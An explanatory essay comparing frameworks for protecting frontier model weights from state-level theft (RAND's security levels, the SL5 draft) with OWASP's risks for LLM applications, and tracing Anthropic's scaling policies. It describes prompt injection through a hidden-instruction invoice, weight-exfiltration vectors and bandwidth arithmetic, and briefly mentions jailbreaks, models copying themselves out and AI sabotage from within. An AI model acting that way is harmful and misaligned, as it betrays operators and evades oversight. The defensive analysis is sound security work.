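# Protecting Frontier Model Weights and Securing AI Applications: Two Sets of Security Frameworks Compared

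## What is being protected, and from whom

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and the information that passes through them, from theft, tampering and misuse. Two bodies of written guidance address it. Lab-level frameworks are for the companies that train the most capable models, and they focus mainly on preventing foreign intelligence services from stealing those models. Application-security frameworks are for anyone who builds a product on a model and wants to keep the product from leaking data or doing damage.

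The central lab-level document is *Securing AI Model Weights* by RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation. It is based largely on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Its counterpart on the application side is the Top 10 for LLM Applications by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Both documents are about "AI security", but they give different advice. The difference is easiest to see by following one model from the developer's data centre to a customer's phone.

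### From training cluster to application

A developer trains a model in a training cluster, a data centre full of specialised chips, by running a very long computation over text and other data. The computation adjusts a huge set of numbers, the model weights, which end up holding the model's abilities. In 2024, RAND estimated that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage. That is large for a file but small given the cost of producing it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both since replaced by newer models.

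Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief therefore has a strong reason to steal the weights instead of training a rival model. The thief would still need hardware and the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, but RAND thought it might be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

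The weights file moves around inside the company because researchers train the model further for particular tasks, study its internals and use it in their own work, and each of these uses needs a machine that can read the weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers' own hardware, including laptops, sometimes still held weights, but that she expected developers to move the files back into the data centres.

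Customers normally have no access to the weights. The developer keeps them on servers it controls and offers an application programming interface (API), through which the customer's program sends text and gets text back. According to RAND, the API can also provide the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, and let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The exception is on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model independently and the developer no longer controls every copy.

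The last stage belongs to the customer. For example, a bank might give its account holders a chat assistant that uses a model the bank rents through the API. The bank writes the assistant's standing instructions, decides which account records and policy documents it can look up, and connects it to tools, such as ones that freeze a lost card or set up a payment. Those tools make the assistant an agent, an AI system that acts as well as answers. The bank never has the weights, so it can't inspect or lose them, but it can lose its account holders' money.

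### Threat models, controls and three objectives

Whether the bank or the developer is secure depends on who might attack it, and threat modelling is the process of working that out. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side of something, such as a piece of data, an application or a whole environment.

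Labs protecting model weights and companies securing AI applications start from very different threat models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is at the extreme end of the lab side. It is a first draft of requirements from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from the frontier AI companies. It plans for an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public and a budget of up to $1 billion. On the application side, a bank's threat model might start with a customer who types a crafty prompt into the chat window. It might also include a stranger who hides instructions in an invoice that the customer then uploads.

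A control is one specified safeguard. NIST's *security control* entry ties the word to three objectives, which security people call the CIA triad, and OpenSSF's *CIA Triad* entry, in the glossary of the Open Source Security Foundation, defines all three:

- **Confidentiality** means that only authorised people can get at information. A spy who copies the weights has broken it.
- **Integrity** means that nobody changes or destroys information improperly. An attacker who slips poisoned examples into the training data, so that the finished model misbehaves on a certain phrase, has broken it.
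- **Availability** means that people can get at information and use it when they need to. Someone who floods the bank's assistant with requests until it stops answering has broken it.

One control can serve more than one objective. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, which makes it harder for a lone insider to steal a model or tamper with it.

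RAND's 2024 report is almost entirely about keeping model weights confidential. It treats the model's integrity and availability, and the misuse of legitimate APIs, as important but out of scope. Later lab-level work is broader. Thiergart and colleagues cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, and they want to protect research software and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the first to the techniques and know-how behind the models. These are harder to guard because a company can gather its weights onto a few servers, but ideas are spread across code, chat messages and the memories of the people who had them.

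OWASP's list also addresses all three objectives, but for different assets. Among the 2026 entries listed in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, sensitive information disclosure is a failure of confidentiality, and data and model poisoning is a failure of integrity. Unbounded consumption, where an application lets users make unlimited requests, threatens availability and can raise operating costs.

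### Three kinds of document

The documents also differ in kind, which causes at least as much confusion as their subject matter.

RAND's framework has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the class of attacker operations that a system at that level could probably thwart. RAND lists measures for each level as a benchmark, but describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It uses levels because general security frameworks had moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. That works well enough when a breach mostly hurts the organisation itself. But it also lets two companies reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough, which RAND saw as a problem when a breach would harm the public.

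OWASP's framework is a ranked list of risks. Each entry describes a way applications go wrong and what a team can do about it, and the order is advice about where to look first. The list doesn't classify applications as secure or insecure.

The third kind is a catalogue of controls. The most relevant here is NIST's SP 800-53, which covers information systems of any sort. It doesn't rank the controls by urgency or tie them to a class of attacker. Many controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, AC-6(1), reproduced in the *Rev5 Control Guidance* from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, requires an organisation to authorise certain people and roles to access certain security functions, and the organisation specifies which ones. An overlay is a document that selects and adapts controls from the catalogue for one kind of system, and it may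 fill in some of the blanks. The SL5 Standard is written as an overlay on SP 800-53 but takes its goal from RAND's scale.

Because the kinds differ, meeting one is little evidence of meeting another. Suppose the developer and the bank both implement AC-6(1). The developer fills the blanks with the six engineers who may change the access rules for the weights, and the bank fills them with the administrators of its chat assistant. Both satisfy the control, but neither has shown which attackers it could stop. Similarly, RAND's benchmarks for SL3 include implementing NIST SP 800-171 (a separate set of security requirements) or something equivalent as only one item among dozens, alongside insider-threat programmes and physical sweeps for unauthorised devices.

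A level on one scale doesn't carry over to another, even when the two scales have the same design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a developer that might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its research ideas at level 2, so a developer's claim to be at level 4 is meaningless unless it specifies what is protected at that level.

| | Lab-level frameworks | Application-security frameworks |
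| --- | --- | --- |
| Asset | Model weights first; in later documents also research secrets, inputs and outputs | The data, money and systems that an application can reach |
| Attacker assumed | A stated class, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Anyone who can get text to the model or tamper with its data or suppliers; for some risks no attacker at all |
| Reader | Security teams at frontier developers, and policymakers | Developers, architects, security teams and security chiefs at organisations that use models |
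| Publisher | RAND; the SL5 Task Force | OWASP; NIST |
| Form of the document | A scale of levels with benchmark measures; for SL5, also an overlay | A ranked list of risks with mitigations; a catalogue of controls and its overlays |
| What counts as success | An operation of the stated class would probably fail to get the asset | A model that is wrong, or that someone has fooled, can do little harm |

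NIST fits its column only loosely. SP 800-53 predates the subject, and NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced an overlay for AI developers as well as several for organisations that use AI.

### Two inspections of one bank

Suppose the bank's board wants to know whether the new assistant is secure, and hires two reviewers.

The first assessor works from RAND's levels and hardly looks at the bank. She asks the developer how many copies of the weights exist, who can read them, how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, and how it vets its staff. She treats the bank as a set of API credentials. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits the number of queries from the same credentials and includes monitoring for malicious queries, because a customer can copy some of a model's abilities by querying it often enough. If the bank ran the model on its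 own premises, she would also have to inspect the bank's server room.

At SL5, the top of the scale, the bank may not be able to call the model at all. The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no connection to the outside, and they mainly have in mind a developer whose models do AI research in-house. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5.

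The second reviewer works from OWASP's list and entirely within the bank. He starts with prompt injection, text that makes a model act against its operator's intentions, so he lists every way text reaches the assistant: chat messages, uploaded files and the documents it looks up. Then he checks what the assistant could do after a successful injection. OWASP warns against excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP advises limiting the number of tools, what each tool does and what it has permission to access. The reviewer therefore asks whether the assistant needs to set up payments or only freeze cards. He also looks for errors that involve no attacker. If the assistant states the wrong overdraft fee as fact and a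 customer acts on it, OWASP counts that as misinformation.

A customer could upload an invoice with hidden instructions that cause the bank's assistant to send a payment to a stranger. This could happen even if the developer were at SL5, because the attack doesn't involve stealing the weights. If a spy at the developer copied the weights, the bank's assistant would still answer customers as before, and the second reviewer's report would remain accurate.

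Protecting model weights and securing AI applications overlap at the API. Infosecurity Magazine's account of unbounded consumption includes stealing intellectual property by using a model's answers to clone it. RAND leaves most prompt injection out of its list of attacks, but includes cases where a prompt gets the system to execute code, because that could be a step towards stealing the weights.

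### Questions and positions

The two groups of documents look separate, and one can partly test this by checking whether they cite each other and whether the same safeguards appear in both under different names. It is harder to judge whether they should be separate, because a division of labour between developer and customer can be sensible even when nobody planned it. A risk might also go unaddressed because one group assigns it to the developer and the other to the customer.

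Thiergart points out that someone who steals a model can remove its safety training, and that the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what. People who start from the weights therefore argue that application-level safeguards all depend on the weights not having been stolen.

Those who start from the application reply that almost nobody holds frontier weights, while a great many organisations connect models to their data and tools. In OWASP's press release for the new edition (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, says security has to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be tricked, and put enforceable limits on what the AI can access, decide and do. A bank can act on that advice right away, whereas it can do little about a foreign intelligence service that has infiltrated its supplier.

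The remaining position is that both sides are protecting information systems, and that one catalogue of controls could serve them both, with a different overlay for each job. The SL5 Standard already builds on SP 800-53, as does NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project called COSAiS until October 2026. A shared catalogue would let the bank and its supplier describe their safeguards in the same terms, but it wouldn't determine which attacker each of them has to stop.

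## The case for starting from the model weights

One reason to start with the weights is that a developer can do very little once they are stolen. A developer can cancel a customer's stolen API key, but a stolen weights file keeps working on whatever hardware the thief has, and nobody can cancel, patch or recover it. RAND (2024) counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

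The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Besides the loss of safety training that Thiergart described, the developer can no longer monitor or refuse the thief's requests, or close the thief's account.

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the cost of talent and infrastructure as well as training. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report, pointed this out in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. States have a further motive, according to Thiergart and colleagues. A model that can do AI research could help its owner build better models quickly, so a rival state would want to have it or to stop anyone else from having it.

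States have the means as well. RAND collected public figures on state cyber operations: US spy agencies carried out 231 in 2011, the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for them in 2020, and North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million on them. None of these figures concerns AI companies, but they suggest that a state could afford to try to steal model weights.

RAND concentrates on the weights, although a developer has other secrets, partly because they combine the computing power, data and ideas that went into them, and partly because they are easier to guard. Training data often comes from public sources, and many engineers need to know the architecture, which is small enough to memorize. The weights are enormous, and most people who use them never need to read the numbers themselves. This is to some extent an argument from convenience, and RAND's later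 work addresses research ideas, which are harder to protect.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND sorted attackers into classes, which it calls operational capacities, listed the methods of stealing weights, estimated which attackers could use each method, and then matched defences to attackers. Each class describes a single operation, so the budgets below are for one attempt on one target.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Whom RAND has in mind | Level meant to stop it |
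| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with much less money and much more access | $1 million | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
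| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources such as legal cover | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, several years, with access that a state has built up over decades | $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5 |

The leading cyber powers appear in two of RAND's attacker categories, OC4 and OC5. RAND thinks that each power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of targets face an OC5 operation. A developer choosing between SL4 and SL5 is therefore guessing how badly a state wants the model.

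RAND groups criminal gangs and unhappy researchers together in OC3, though they have little in common, because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures needed for each only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets.

For the second step, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. It included a vector if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts testified to attacks that had left no public evidence.

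| Category | Vectors | An example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Hiding a backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
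| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the system run code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading signals that leak from the hardware |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in the building |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment before the company receives it |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting an agent hired |

Only five of the 38 attack vectors are specific to AI. The rest threaten any company with a valuable secret, and some are mundane. The breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. The software's maker had fixed it more than two years earlier.

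Next, experts scored the feasibility of each vector for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation, by the most capable actor in the class, could use the vector against an average technology company with SL1 security. If a vector consisted of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needed other attacks to steal them.

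Each score is for a single operation, so repeated attempts raise the danger. If one attempt had a 5% chance of working, 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of at least one success.

The scores then helped RAND decide where each defence belonged. RAND put the defences against a vector at the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1. For example, if a way of reading a chip's radio emissions scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 2 for OC4, defences against it would belong at SL4. The rule is cautious, since a score of 2 out of 5 is enough to trigger it. RAND used the results only as a starting point and adjusted the lists in several rounds with its experts, partly to add redundant layers in case some defences failed.

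The scoring also showed which attacks only states are likely to manage. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* puts their number at eight in its chapter on attack vectors but at about a dozen in a summary figure. A company that has only defended itself against criminals may never have considered these attacks.

The scores are the least reliable part of the method. Most of the experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and RAND reports a rough average of what they said. They largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter most for the argument. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like a machine's emissions, and over whether states have large stocks of zero-days, software flaws the maker hasn't yet found. They mostly agreed that nobody knew the right scores for the AI-specific vectors.

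RAND suspects that the estimates are too low. Many national security experts told it that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of detected attacks would miss most of them. Estimates of what an attack costs can also mislead. If a working attack on a popular browser costs $500,000, that may deter fewer thieves than one would expect, because a state that has already developed one can use it repeatedly at little extra cost.

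### What each level adds

The levels are cumulative. SL1 stops only the most trivial attackers. It consists of ordinary good practice: multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products and a cloud provider's guarded data centre. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy security tools, because home-made ones are likely to introduce more vulnerabilities than they fix.

At SL2, a company applies industry best practice everywhere. It stores the weights only on servers, tracks every copy on its network, and keeps the encryption keys in a management system. Outside reviewers test the defences, and the company pays people who report flaws. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

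SL3 deals with insiders. Staff can access the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and more than one person must approve sensitive operations. The company also plants honeypots (decoys that expose intruders) and hires an elite outside team to attack it, giving the team full access to its designs and code. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights.

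RAND's recommendations for SL4 no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. Dedicated hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The company adopts confidential computing, in which the chip protects data even while processing it. It also vets its investors, bans unauthorised devices and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. The number of independent security layers rises to four.

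SL5 has eight. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except for production use. Engineers prove mathematically that key pieces of hardware behave as designed, and the model takes the same time over every answer so that attackers can't learn anything from its timing. The company uses only extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own components, and gives executives personal protection. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart the attackers each level is meant to stop, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected companies to need help from the national security community.

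A company can't make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more in another. Excellent software security won't protect the weights if a spy can bribe an administrator, or if a researcher has forgotten a copy on an unprotected server.

### The design for SL5

The SL5 Task Force started work in March 2025 to give developers the option of operating at SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them switch within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to operate at that level now. Thiergart and colleagues therefore began with what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Their draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, is deliberately incomplete, and they expect to refine it considerably. They plan to map the requirements from the US Department of Defense's existing high-security baseline in later versions, which will probably also cover models that might copy themselves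 out in more detail.

They assume an attacker at RAND's OC5 level. Everything with access to the protected material sits inside what they call Red Zones, which follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its secrets. A Red Zone has shielding against radio leaks, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind someone else. The racks that process the most sensitive models have their own shielding, which weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

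The network inside the Red Zones is air-gapped (it has no outside connection), but it can join several sites, including remote offices, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the traffic.

This network contains the Weight Enclaves, smaller zones for every system that reads the weights directly. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internals all happen there. An enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody can run ad hoc experiments inside it. Less restricted work happens outside the enclave but still within the air gap. For example, a model in the enclave can write the code for an experiment, and that code can run outside without full human review as long as it stays in a confined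 environment with few privileges.

The proposed design is also meant to protect the weights from the computer running them. A model runs on accelerators, which are specialised chips plugged into a host computer. If the host can read an accelerator's memory, a hacker who takes over the host can read the weights. In this design, the accelerator controls its own memory. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator blocks the host's access, decrypts and processes the data, and encrypts the results before restoring access. The accelerator also proves its identity with a key installed at the factory, runs only signed code, and resists physical tampering.

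Developers can't yet buy all this. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a protected area of the host's processor, and that commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks. A compromised host could also leak data by running permitted operations in a certain order. The chip could allow only an approved sequence, or the developer could bundle operations into larger blocks and check each block for leaks. Chip makers have to build in such features before they finalise a design, so developers need to ask for them years ahead.

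People have their own five tiers, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much they can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government security clearances, and the top two tiers also require interviews with the employee and their referees. From SenL-3, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4 they also give notice of travel, and at SenL-5 they also accept restrictions that continue after their employment ends. Only people at SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present.

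### The outbound bandwidth limit

Most of these measures are meant to keep an attacker from reaching the weights, but the outbound bandwidth limit is meant for an attacker who already has. Hardware at the edge of the enclave caps how much data can leave per second, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media.

A 1-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) and about 22 hours at 100 Mbit/s. A thief who used only a tenth of the slower link to avoid notice would need about two and a half years. These figures are only illustrative. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set the threshold according to its model's size and the attackers it expects.

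The limit is workable because text takes up far less data than weights. A 1 Mbit/s link can carry about 20,000 English words a second, more than any team of researchers could read. Developers with automated research most need the limit, but they may also find it the hardest to work within because they may need far more bandwidth. If 10,000 copies of the model each sent out 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, they would need 16 Mbit/s, which is enough to send out a terabyte in less than six days.

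Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data out of the enclave: delete the model's reasoning before its answer leaves, combine results, or send out only a high-level plan for a less capable model outside to carry out. They acknowledge that the method fails if the weights aren't much larger than the necessary output. A thief could also compress the weights, and a copy a quarter of the original size would take a quarter of the time to send out.

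RAND's experts had already disagreed about output limits in 2024. Some considered them incredibly useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right about different companies. A low cap gives a developer months to catch an intruder, but only if the developer's normal traffic fits under it.

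### What the designers don't yet know

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its employees well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service, and think it may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. It is also unclear how far employers may monitor staff in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand a state, even with several encryption devices in series. In any case, enclaves can't connect directly to each other by network. A developer that spreads one training run over several sites would have to carry the data between them. They tentatively give the example of exchanging updates daily on physical media. Such training might prove infeasible. A third major question is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data,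 which is still a research problem.

Suitable accelerators may not arrive in time. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, but raises the question of whether this provides meaningful assurance. A developer that followed version 0.1 exactly couldn't yet claim to be at SL5, because the draft leaves out most of the ordinary controls that a high-security site also needs.

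### Protecting what people know

Even if a developer secures its weights, a spy could still steal the knowledge that went into them. RAND's second report, published in July 2026, applies the same method to this knowledge, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a few stolen ideas could substitute for a great deal of hardware.

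A thief can run a stolen model immediately, but needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to make use of a stolen idea. The idea can then improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but could have made any language model they trained much more usable.

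The bandwidth limit doesn't protect knowledge, which is much smaller than a weights file and more widely spread. A 500-word description of a new training method could be sent over the same 1 Mbit/s link in about a fortieth of a second, or a thief could memorize it. Some ideas are even visible in how a finished product behaves. The valuable ideas are no bigger than the rest. Workshop participants thought that the attention mechanism behind modern language models could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

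The 2026 list has 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including looking over someone's shoulder, learning from former employees, and getting a researcher to reveal information in conversation. The experts rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, because these exploit mistakes such as exposed passwords. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. The panel had only 20 participants, but its emphasis makes sense for an asset that consists of what people know.

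RAND again matches five levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to the five classes of attacker. These levels add to the protection for the weights, since a stolen model can reveal some of the techniques behind it. The main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, the company informally limits information to the teams that need it. At ISL3, the company formalises this with sensitivity labels, authorisation lists and a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the company also plants false information to catch leakers and makes staff take holidays so that someone else might notice irregularities in their work. At ISL5, nobody can belong to two of the top compartments or work remotely on the protected ideas, and employees may have to live on site.

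These rules hinder research because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, which strict compartments prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be sharper for ideas than for weights.

### Can any defence stop a state?

A few of the security experts RAND consulted believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, which would put the top of the scale out of reach, while others thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker. History supports the pessimists, since RAND's list of victims that had invested heavily in security includes several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. An air gap doesn't guarantee protection either, because one of the 38 attack vectors is digital access to air-gapped networks.

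Defenders of the levels can reply that SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations, not all of them. The lower levels are worth having even if SL5 fails, because states aren't the only thieves. If a developer reaches SL4, a state can no longer expect a standard operation to work and has to use one of the few top-priority operations it can mount, so it may decide to direct that effort elsewhere. The bandwidth limit also still works after an intruder gets in.

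These replies are convincing against the claim that defence is pointless, but they are weaker evidence that SL5, as Thiergart and colleagues describe it, would stop an OC5 operation. Much of the relevant evidence is secret, and the experts who judge it disagree. In the 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections such as shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states. The intelligence participants may have seen attacks that the others haven't, but outsiders can't check this.

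RAND mostly assumes that state attackers are foreign governments working in secret. It warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

### Would SL5 slow research too much?

A developer might accept all of this and still refuse to adopt such rules, because a competitor without them would overtake it. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. For example, they disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights could never be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

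RAND thinks better interfaces would ease the problem. A researcher who can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it doesn't have to be trusted as much, so more people can work with it safely. Thiergart and colleagues build on the same idea by letting rapid experiments run outside the enclave. They mainly have in-house research in mind, where losing outside customers would also be a smaller loss than it is today.

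That doesn't remove the drawbacks. Researchers who study a model's internals would have to submit code for testing and signing instead of trying out ideas immediately, and a company with several data centres might have to give up training one model across them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was both necessary and expensive. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense in a particular case.

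Whether a developer should build its security around its model weights probably depends on how long the weights will stay valuable. If rivals are likely to match a model within a few months, it makes little sense to rebuild a company around protecting it. The case is much stronger for a model that can automate AI research, because a thief could use it to catch up and then keep advancing. But secure buildings and chips take years to develop, so a developer that waits until it has such a model will have started too late.

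## How the levels entered company policies and law

AI companies' safety policies set out in advance which safeguards, including stronger security, each dangerous capability will require. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Its later post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the idea as a set of if-then commitments: if a model can do something dangerous enough, the company must protect it better against misuse and theft.

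Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. RAND defined what it takes to stop each class of attacker but didn't tell companies which class to defend against. Each company makes that choice in its own policy and can later change it.

### The thieves Anthropic planned for

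Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. These resemble RAND's security levels, but an ASL covers misuse by customers as well as theft. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science undergraduate, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required ASL-3 security for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

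Anthropic listed the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and any states that target Anthropic specifically. RAND draws roughly the same line between SL3 and SL4.

The two scales treat insiders differently. RAND includes disgruntled employees among the attackers that SL3 must stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded "sophisticated" insiders from those that ASL-3 must stop. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new definition covers anyone who has standing access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A researcher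 who works with the weights every day therefore counts as a sophisticated insider, even if she knows nothing about hacking, so a company could now meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. The weapons threat involved large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. The threat from automated research was that AI systems might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights. The argument about weapons seems incomplete, because a single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

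Within those limits, ASL-3 was demanding. Anthropic expected it to require 5–10% of its employees to do security or closely related work. Its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists the controls it was planning in October 2024. They include approval by several people for temporary access to the weights, research tools that don't need direct access to them, sweeps for listening devices, and honeypots containing fake weights. Many of these also appear in RAND's SL3 benchmark, and version 2.2 lists RAND's 2024 report among the guidance to follow where appropriate.

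Under the policy, if Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 security standard for a model, it would use interim measures that gave the same assurance, or delete the weights if such measures were impossible. It would also pause the training of any equally or more capable model until the standard was in place.

ASL-4, the level above ASL-3, was meant to stop state-level adversaries from stealing the weights, but Anthropic never clearly defined the standard. The company said it would need at least ASL-4 for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, and expected to need it for one that substantially helped a state's weapons programme.

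### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and replaced this system. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, but it has moved protection against states to the industry recommendations, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), describes this protection as "security roughly in line with RAND SL4".

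Anthropic also dropped the implied promise to pause. Its main argument is that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a further reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

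The old promise was also weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could relax them if others lagged behind, but now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead.

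| Anthropic's policy | Capability that triggers it | Attackers to stop | Attackers left out | RAND level named? | Who judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025: ASL-3 security | Helps people with basic training make weapons of mass destruction, or does an entry-level researcher's job | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, staff without access to the weights, untargeted state hacking | States targeting Anthropic, about ten state-like groups, insiders with access | No, but RAND's report is listed as guidance | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
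| 2025: ASL-4 security | Dramatically accelerates AI progress, or (expected) substantially helps a state's weapons programme | State-level adversaries | Never clearly defined | No | Never clearly defined |
| 2026: own commitment | Helps people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | As for ASL-3, whose protections Anthropic keeps | As for ASL-3 | No | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases |
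| 2026: industry recommendation | Replaces scarce experts in making novel weapons, or automates AI research | Well-resourced groups; for automated research, top-tier states and the most privileged insiders | Actors bound by a credible safety regime | Yes, roughly SL4 | Ideally independent third parties |

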